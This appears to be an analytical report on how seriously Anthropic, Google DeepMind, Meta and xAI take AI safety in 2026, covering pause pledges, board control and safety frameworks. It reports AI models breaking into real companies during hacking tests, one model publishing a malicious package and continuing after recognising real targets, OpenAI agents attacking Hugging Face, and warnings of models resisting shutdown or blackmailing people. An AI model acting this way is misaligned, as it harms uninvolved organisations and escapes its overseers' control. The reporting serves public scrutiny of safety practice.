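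The change drew criticism. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. A panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, but still ranked Anthropic above the others.

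The new condition has another problem if other companies adopt it. If four developers are within a few months of each other and each will pause only when it has a significant lead, none will pause, however dangerous their models become, even if all four want to. The condition could still matter if one company pulled well ahead. Mowshowitz thought in autumn 2026 that Anthropic clearly had the best model available, so it might eventually have to decide whether its lead was significant.

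The original promise required little sacrifice when Anthropic made it, because its models were far from the dangerous levels. It began to require more as the models improved and rivals caught up, and the company then withdrew it. Keeping it would have been much stronger evidence that Anthropic believes in the danger. Anthropic did at least rewrite the rule in public, whereas NASA formally kept its launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters but waived it six times. OpenAI's framework already allowed an exception based on what rivals do, so the two companies are now closer on this point than their reputations suggest.

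### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic bans the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When it publicly insisted on these limits in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk to national security". The Pentagon also suggested it could force Anthropic to drop the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence. This account comes from Anthropic's own prospectus, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

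Anthropic told investors that holding to its position had cost it revenue. Lost government work was probably only part of that, because a supply-chain label can also deter private companies that want to stay on good terms with the Pentagon. Still, the loss did not slow the business much. Based on The Tech Portal's figures, revenue rose from under $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third.

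The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will lose business over a principle. In February its leaders could not know how far the government would go, and a company that cared only about sales would have given in. They may also have expected some benefit, since the stand won them sympathy even among OpenAI's employees, but few companies would provoke the president for publicity.

The dispute is weaker evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes loss of control, the risk that most concerned its founders. It was about what people may do with an AI system, and the founders list authoritarian abuse as a separate category of risk. Anthropic also continued to sell its models to governments for other work, including intelligence collection. And its leaders have compromised on other principles about authoritarian power: Amodei had told staff in 2025 that the company would seek money from Gulf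 states. So Anthropic will defend some limits even when doing so hurts the company, but outsiders can't assume that a pause in training is one of them.

### The breaches disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face revealed the attack that turned out to come from OpenAI's agents, Anthropic admitted that its own models had broken into three real organisations. This happened during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models included Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers download, and the package ran on 15 systems.

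The tests went back to April, so the earliest problems had gone unnoticed for about three months. That reflects as badly on Anthropic's monitoring as the escapes do on OpenAI's. In some ways it is worse, because Hugging Face announced its attack within days. A company that expects its models to misbehave should have been watching them during tests designed to bring out their hacking skills, and it could have noticed that a test was connected to other people's computers without foreseeing a new kind of danger.

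Anthropic's mistakes did much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face. But luck may explain part of the difference, and safety scientists advise judging a near miss by what could have happened.

The company's response was better than its monitoring. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pauses that month, these measures came straight after an accident, so the same caution applies. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. It also warned investors that its models might gain access to other organisations' systems, although they had already done so by then.

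### The warning to investors

Nearly a third of Anthropic's filed prospectus is about risk. The company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to keep themselves running.

This warning is weak evidence of what the founders believe. A company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus can face lawsuits if the risk materialises, so careful lawyers would want the warning there even if the founders thought it was nonsense. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger in the prospectus. He found that it mentioned extinction only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could.

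Anthropic said more about its good intentions. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical Los Angeles Times column, reports 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" and quotes the company's admission that it can't promise to achieve that purpose. This does not seem to have deterred investors, who paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 Anthropic first proposed. The company also sold about 155 million more shares than planned.

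### What the listing changed

The sale raised $81.3 billion, and a group of large technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic now has about three times what it owes over the next year, so it could afford to hold back a model for a few months. But it can't pay the full $895 billion without enormous growth, which a long pause would put in doubt.

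Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry, because before the listing it created a special share for its seven founders that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company's leaders previously had no extra voting power. The share keeps its power even if the founders give away nearly all their other stock, but lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, its votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, so an even split over safety could let the investors whose influence the share was meant to limit decide the vote.

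The Trust still elects most of the board, and its power does not expire. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees get their own special shares for this kind of vote, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has given its staff a formal way to do something similar.

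This arrangement protects the company's purpose if the founders and staff care more about it than the trustees do, but not if the founders and staff are the ones who stop caring. The Trust would be most useful if Anthropic's leaders wanted to release something they shouldn't and most employees agreed, but the leaders and employees could apparently outvote it then.

Other details of the board also favour the founders. Because the Trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its usual rules on independent directors, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI specialist,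 but Narasimhan works in an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them, which few AI executives have had to do.

*'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. They must wait up to 180 days to sell most of the rest, and the founders must wait up to a year. Until then, staff have a strong reason to hope that nothing hurts the share price, as a delayed model or an alarming report might. Once they can sell, many will be rich enough to resign over a disagreement without worrying about money. That could make them more willing to object, or it could lead those who would object to leave.

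### What Amodei promised afterwards

On the day of the listing, Amodei published a message promising that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", and argued that the new money made it easier to do the right thing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

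Taken literally, Amodei's promise is stronger than the company's own policy because it contains no exception for competitors. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may carry on without adequate safeguards if it has no significant lead, and in the prospectus it declined to slow down alone. Amodei may have meant the promise to operate within the policy, or been carried away by the occasion. Anthropic could settle the question by putting the unconditional promise back into the policy.

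Amodei also said the company's talent would have to go "even more so than it has already" towards checking that its systems are safe. He gave no figure, so this promise will be even harder to verify than OpenAI's pledge of computing power to Superalignment.

### The technical staff and the rest of the company

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026. A founder can personally choose the first fifty employees for their views on catastrophic risk, but a company of thousands also needs salespeople, lawyers and managers, many of whom will join because it is successful.

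Mowshowitz, drawing on his conversations with people at several AI companies, writes in thezvi that Anthropic works hard on its safety culture and that the effort shows, especially among the technical staff, who feel more responsibility than their counterparts elsewhere. He says much of the rest of the company does not share this sense of responsibility, and some people there assume they will muddle through because they are better at "operational excellence" than their rivals. He thinks even the technical staff badly underestimate the problem.

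This is one person's impression, and employees who want to talk to a writer known for worrying about extinction are probably not typical. He is also more pessimistic than most researchers, so almost any company would disappoint him. But the attitude he describes closely resembles overconfidence after a good record, which is the first stage of decline in the nuclear panel's account. The summer's breaches also suggest that Anthropic's operations were not excellent.

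Less is public about how the company treats employees who disagree. Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that Anthropic had put promises not to criticise it into some severance agreements. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. OpenAI's exit agreements were harsher, but both companies had made it harder for former staff to speak. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was able to warn publicly that AI could kill everyone, which shows that a former employee can now speak out. A harder test is whether a current employee who says the same thing internally, and tries to delay a model because of it, can still expect a promotion.

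## Google DeepMind: concern about catastrophe inside a large corporation

DeepMind's founders worried about human extinction a decade before Anthropic existed. Shane Legg, who started the London laboratory in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. He said that the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

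In 2014 the founders sold DeepMind to Google, which could pay for decades of research out of its advertising profits. But anyone at DeepMind who wants to hold back a model has to persuade Google, which needs the model for its products.

### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind, and the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on using DeepMind's work for military purposes. Facebook had reportedly offered more money but would not accept an ethics board. If so, the founders gave up some of their own money for a safeguard, which is good evidence that their concern was sincere.

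The Economist's sister magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, would put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. On paper, this was a major concession by Google, but the company never published the board's membership. The board reportedly met only once, in 2015, at SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, helped found OpenAI a few months later.

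The military condition did not last either. In 2018, after staff protested against a defence contract, Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it let the Pentagon use Gemini, which DeepMind builds, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal after arguing against it internally for months.

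### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google to regain some independence. According to a 2021 report in The Wall Street Journal, they wanted a legal structure like the ones non-profit groups use, because they thought a single corporation should not control powerful AI. DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The newspaper also reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

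Google's refusal is easy to understand, because it had covered DeepMind's losses for years and waived £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt in 2019 alone. Few companies would spend that much on a technology and then give up control of it just as it became valuable. The founders had already sold their shares, so they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

The safeguards DeepMind's founders won in 2014 relied on Google to restrain itself, and outsiders had no way to check whether it did. The founders never secured legal power comparable to that of OpenAI's non-profit board, which could dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023, even though it couldn't make the decision last.

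### From the 2023 merger to the change of leader

ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 made Google fear for its search business, and the company declared a "code red". In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said in the announcement that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

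Hassabis became head of the combined unit, so people who had long worried about AGI now ran the development of Google's most capable models. This gave them more influence than an ethics board that hardly met could have. It also made them responsible for keeping Google's products competitive.

Power then moved towards California. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), in June 2025 Google made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, its chief AI architect, a new post reporting directly to Pichai. He moved from London to California, and Pichai's memo listed "faster iteration" among its goals, Reuters reported.

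On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind and became its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice-president, without the chief executive title, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

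Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis, so the change matters less for launches than it seems. Kavukcuoglu has also been at DeepMind for 13 years, and Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu had championed its mission from the start. But Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, later supported the autumn's calls to slow down, and has a Nobel Prize. He was probably the person at Google best placed to tell Pichai that a release had to be delayed, and he can now only advise.

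Google published messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that it was critical to "get the next steps right". Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work". Neither message mentions safety or risk by name. Both men knew that investors would read the messages, so the omission is weak evidence of what they think, but it sets a tone for the staff.

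### Who can stop a launch

Google has described four internal bodies that deal with the risks of its models:

- The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).
- The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams involved. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.
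- The AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads, studies extreme risks from AGI and recommends safety measures, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained.
- The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities.

The Launch Review forum is the only one of the four bodies that Google publicly says can approve a release, and presumably it can also refuse one. In its description, Google doesn't name the forum's members or say how they decide, whether they have ever refused a release, or whether Pichai can overrule them. Legg's council, which concentrates on catastrophic risk, makes recommendations.

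DeepMind also has a safety framework, which it first published in May 2024 and has revised three times. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated 17 April. The framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a safety case for each model before it goes into broad use. As at OpenAI, those who want to launch a model must therefore show that it is safe.

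The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, partly because it requires better protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. But the review calls the new governance section "thin" and says the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

Google also has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of the votes. If the Launch Review forum and Pichai disagreed about a dangerous model, nobody with a legal duty to put safety first could step in. The Foundation and the trust have serious weaknesses, but outsiders can at least find out roughly what they are allowed to do.

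In late August 2026, news came out that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and be less able to find risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). They also worried about the team's access, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

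Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google had argued for the opposite arrangement when it moved other responsibility teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. Moving the team out of the laboratory avoids the conflict of interest that critics see in OpenAI's merged research and safety group. But it may have created another, because a lobbying department has an interest in reassuring politicians.

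### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model. It did not publish a model card with the release. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google published a short one on 16 April and added detailed results on dangerous capabilities on 28 April, more than a month after people had started using the model.

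In 2023 Google publicly promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul it agreed to be open about how it tests for severe risks. When TechCrunch asked about the missing report, Google said the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish its model card when it became generally available.

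This answer would be reasonable if only a few hundred volunteers were testing the model, but within days Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone with a free account. A dangerous model does the same harm whether or not its maker calls it experimental, and if the label is enough to postpone the report, a company can delay it indefinitely by keeping the label.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It also said the institute had received the model only after its public release.

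The late results were not especially alarming. Google found that the model had reached none of its critical levels, although it had triggered an early warning in cybersecurity. Google released the model before the safety paperwork was ready, but the episode doesn't show that it believed the model was dangerous.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. It published a report on severe risks alongside the launch in late 2025 and says it gave the AI Security Institute early access. Apollo Research and other outside firms also assessed the model. The criticism may have helped, and Google deserves some credit for changing its practice, even if it never admitted the fault.

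### Gemini's three break-ins

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills. Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, ran the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the attacker has to find hidden information on a target's computers. The target was a fictional company, but a bug gave Gemini access to the internet, and a real company had the same name.

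Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's service. It also searched the web for the name, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them to get into more systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Irregular told Google about this in late July, TechRadar reported in *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

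Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini had treated the websites as part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases. Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, carried on after identifying the companies it was accessing as real, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If both accounts are right, Gemini behaved better, and Google's training may be part of the reason.

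Google's reason for not announcing the break-ins is less convincing. It said its safety checks had worked as intended, so it had no need to. But Gemini stopped only after it had broken in, and Google didn't know for about two months. Working checks would have kept a hacking test off the internet, or at least alerted someone in May.

Google could have made the better argument that the people who most needed to know already did, so an announcement would have added little to their safety. It had notified the authorities, and Irregular said it had contacted the affected companies and told every developer whose models were involved. But Anthropic, which learned of its own breaches in the same period, published them on 30 July. Google waited about seven more weeks, during a public debate about whether AI companies could control their models, and lawmakers took part in that debate without knowing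 about the Gemini case.

The delay before late July may have mattered more. Irregular described the Gemini break-ins as the same issue other developers had reported. If someone had noticed the problem in May, they could have fixed the test environment before other models ran in it.

### Safety research and the people who do it

DeepMind's published safety research counts in its favour, because so much work on deceptive AI is hard to explain as publicity for Google. In April 2025 its researchers published a paper of about 145 pages on how to build AGI safely. They assumed that highly capable AI could arrive by 2030, and the risks they considered included systems that deceive their users.

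One of the specific remedies from this research is MONA, a method meant to stop a model from learning long schemes that its overseers can't follow. In ordinary training by trial and reward, a model can learn to take an odd step now because it leads to a reward much later. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for whether an overseer thinks it is a sensible part of a plan, so a scheme the overseer doesn't understand gets no extra reward. But the model may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good.

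In December 2025 other DeepMind researchers considered a future in which AGI emerges from a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They recommended controls on the whole network, including circuit breakers that would halt it. About seven months later hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Those agents were not AGI, but the researchers had been right to study the risks from groups of agents.

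DeepMind's safety team has also published results that count against its own ideas. Neel Nanda leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In March 2025 his team reported that sparse autoencoders, a tool it had worked on extensively, did worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful requests. The team said it would make them a lower priority. Nanda has said openly that he does this work to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

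DeepMind therefore employs people who take the danger as seriously as anyone at Anthropic does, and lets them say so. Their beliefs would matter more if they could delay a release. Turner's experience is discouraging, although his dispute was about military contracts rather than a model's safety. The company also controls what it publishes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could hold back strategic research on generative AI for six months.

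### Whether a rich parent makes caution easier

Google makes large profits from search and cloud computing, so releasing a model late doesn't threaten its survival, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep investors' confidence. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without leading. By this reasoning, Google has the most freedom of the three to be cautious.

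Internal messages suggest that Google is in a hurry despite its wealth. In February 2025 Sergey Brin, one of the company's two controlling shareholders, wrote to the staff working on Gemini that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working 60 hours a week, The New York Times reported. According to The Verge, he also complained that Google was building "nanny products" with too many filters. He was probably referring to chatbots that refuse harmless requests, which is a real fault. But an employee who wanted to add a safeguard that spring would have known that Brin thought Google's products already had too many filters.

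DeepMind staff were still working long hours in 2026. One engineer, who had long worked 60-hour weeks, told Nolan that people pushed themselves because it was a race, and that they burned out. Google replied that the field was intensely competitive and that many of its researchers were publicly excited about their work. Overwork matters for safety because the staff who rush to finish a model also have to notice when a test result looks wrong.

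A large parent company also has more products that depend on each model. Hassabis called DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google", and Gemini now runs inside Search as well as an app with more than 950 million monthly users. A delay at Google can disappoint several groups of managers, each with its own targets, rather than the single group affected at a company with one product.

On the day Hassabis changed jobs, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start a public benefit corporation. Nolan reports that Dean told The New York Times that outside a public company, his team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Dean was promoting his new venture, which counts Alphabet among its investors, but after 27 years at Google he knew how it made such decisions.

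Google has already survived a long delay to a flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which missed three release dates in the summer of 2026. The delay is not evidence of caution, because the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Google's failure to give coding enough priority. Google responded to its lost ground by changing the laboratory's leader and telling staff to speed up. Google could easily withstand a delay of the same length for safety reasons, but a safety researcher who asked for one would have to persuade managers who have just seen that response.

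## Meta and xAI: what a leader believes and what the company does

At Meta and xAI, one person can decide whether to delay a model, while a researcher at Google DeepMind who wants a delay has to persuade several layers of managers. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, thinks the most common fears about AI are overblown. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has warned for more than a decade that AI could wipe out humanity. If leaders' beliefs determined how carefully their companies behave, xAI would be more careful than Meta.

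### Who holds the votes

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive. Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta, but nearly all his shares carry ten votes each, while the shares the public can buy carry one, so he has about 60% of the votes. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them and return.

Musk controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, where he holds most of the votes. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and owns all of it, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026).

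On paper, Zuckerberg has delegated decisions about model safety. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and a director of alignment and risk whom he supervises judge how dangerous each new model would be without safeguards. They then approve it, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards. The board has only a general duty to oversee compliance. In August Zuckerberg promised it a bigger role, saying that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

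The promise has some value, because directors who have to approve the criteria will at least see them. But Zuckerberg can take back any power he grants, and it is unclear how much he leaves to Wang. In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Wang had privately complained that Zuckerberg's micromanagement was suffocating and was slowing progress (summarised in Storyboard18's *Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang flags concerns over Mark Zuckerberg’s 'micromanagement'*). The complaint was not about safety, but an executive who can't make ordinary decisions freely would probably struggle to block a launch that Zuckerberg wanted.

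### Zuckerberg's case for many superintelligences

In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg starts from the fact that people want different things. He argues that any single superintelligence, however well designed, would have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone. More time for alignment research would not help, he says, because no technology can remove this conflict of interests.

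He therefore wants many superintelligent systems that work for different people and businesses and keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, a lone hacker with superhuman skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to repair their software. On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, even for reasons that sound responsible.

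Zuckerberg also asks why anyone who believes AI will make much of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. The answer from Anthropic's founders is that others would build it anyway. But he is right that fear of AI has seldom stopped people from starting AI companies.

His worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and OpenAI's founders shared it in 2017. But his argument assumes that each system will do what its owner wants. Giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer makes courts fairer only if the lawyers represent their clients. If thousands of systems have the same fault because their makers trained them in the same way, they may not check one another. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that having many agents is not enough to ensure that they check one another. Because those agents came from one company, the attack doesn't refute his further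 hope that models from rival laboratories, with different values, would restrain each other.

Biology is a harder case for Zuckerberg than hacking because an attacker may need to release a virus only once, while the defenders have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. He asks for humility because there are few precedents, and observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused major harm with them. If harmful cases start to appear, he writes, Meta should adjust its strategy. This is trial and error in a field where the first error could be the worst. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI because he thought trial and error had become too dangerous.

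Zuckerberg's philosophy also suits his business. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future, who agreed that open-source AI is important but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it gains when people distrust those companies. Zuckerberg's argument could still be right, but the essay is weak evidence of what he would believe if caution were more profitable.

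### LeCun's engineering argument

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, has a different reason for doubting catastrophe. According to iProUP's *El jefe de IA de Meta advierte que la humanidad podría perder* (2026), he wrote on 15 November 2026 that catastrophic scenarios look ridiculous to anyone who understands how the real world works. He added that a superintelligent AI would work for people and be subject to safeguards.

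LeCun has argued this at greater length in debates and interviews for years. He thinks people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In his view, humans want power because they evolved as social animals, and the cleverest people often don't seek it. Machines didn't evolve that way, so they will have the goals engineers give them, and engineers can build in guardrails that limit how machines pursue those goals. He doesn't expect the first designs to be perfect. Engineers made jet engines extremely reliable by building them, testing them and fixing faults, and nobody could have written a full theory of jet safety beforehand. He also thinks today's language models understand the physical world less well than a cat does, which would leave plenty of time to improve the designs.

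Critics answer that an AI can do harm without wishing to dominate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get information for a task, and a system might do that simply because it pursues its assigned goal too well. LeCun could reply that this is a failure of language models, which he considers hard to control and a dead end. He wants to replace them with systems that plan towards explicit objectives and check every plan against guardrails.

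That reply may be right about the machines LeCun hopes to build, but it doesn't apply to what Meta sells now. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes Muse Spark, the company's main model in 2026, as a large language model. Someone who accepts LeCun's whole argument should still worry about whether Meta can control its current products.

### What Meta changed in 2025 and 2026

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislators now use these documents as a reference. Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, just before the deadline. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model if its risk was critical and nobody could find a way to reduce it (Meta, 2025).

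The April 2026 version adds loss of control. Meta defines this as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world, with no feasible way to regain control. Staff now have to consider whether a model might behave well only when it recognises a test, or might disable or evade the programs that monitor it. In a footnote, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system stopped performing as intended, which is much more pessimistic than anything LeCun would accept.

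Other changes are less reassuring. For models at the critical level, Meta has replaced the words "stop development" with the heading "Develop with Mitigations", although it still says it will continue only if safeguards reduce the risk. It will secure these models against theft only as far as is "commercially practicable". The framework also excludes harms that unfold gradually, which Meta says other processes deal with. It might therefore not cover a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines, even if that transfer were irreversible.

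Meta also promised staff a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the framework, with protection from retaliation. But those reports go to an internal governance team, the director of alignment and risk, and Wang, so Wang would receive any complaint that he had wrongly approved a launch.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April and announced its safety report the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The report is dated 28 April, so Meta either published it late or revised it afterwards. By July Meta had a more worrying finding to publish, that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the "high risk" level before the company added safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

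### The retreat from open release

For years Meta let anyone download its Llama models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It kept Muse Spark closed, without releasing the weights, but described this as temporary, according to The Next Web. A closed model is safer in one respect, because the developer can watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can train away a model's refusals, and the developer can't get the copies back.

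Safety was probably not Meta's only reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, the company Wang used to run, and planned to spend at least $115 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026. Spending that much gave it a reason to keep the results from its rivals. In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and said it would do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

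The second promise is hard to reconcile with the July report. Muse Spark 1.1 was dangerous enough to need safeguards, and 1.2 is its successor. Safeguards that Meta runs on its own servers would not apply to a downloaded copy, so the open version would have to lack the dangerous abilities or have protections that users can't remove. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to build such protections. Whether Meta held the open version to the same standard as the closed one is a better test of its framework than its wording.

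### The break-in and the delayed Muse

Days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, it emerged that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a test. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, cited recent break-ins by several companies' models and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. Such a hack may be mostly the fault of the people who set up the test, so it doesn't by itself contradict Meta's July rating for loss of control. But containing an AI during a test is easier than containing one that billions of people use.

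Zuckerberg used the attack on Hugging Face to support his own view, pointing out that the company had relied on widely available open models to repair its systems. This is a fair point about defence, though preventing the agents from escaping would have been better.

The best evidence of caution at Meta is its delay of Muse. Wang wrote in November that the company had put back the launch "for months", and presented this as a safety decision. Meta had already reported the delay to the British Parliament in a written submission on 8 October, according to iProUP. In the submission, Meta also described a newer framework with criteria for stopping, slowing or withholding models, which may reverse some of the softening in the April version.

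Zuckerberg had written in August that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that slowing American releases by a month could add significant risk. If Meta then delayed this model for months because of a safety problem, it accepted a setback he considered serious, which a company indifferent to safety would have avoided. But Meta had no lead to lose, and a company that is behind sometimes delays a model because it isn't good enough. Meta could remove most of the doubt by publishing the test results that led to the delay.

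### Alexandr Wang's warning

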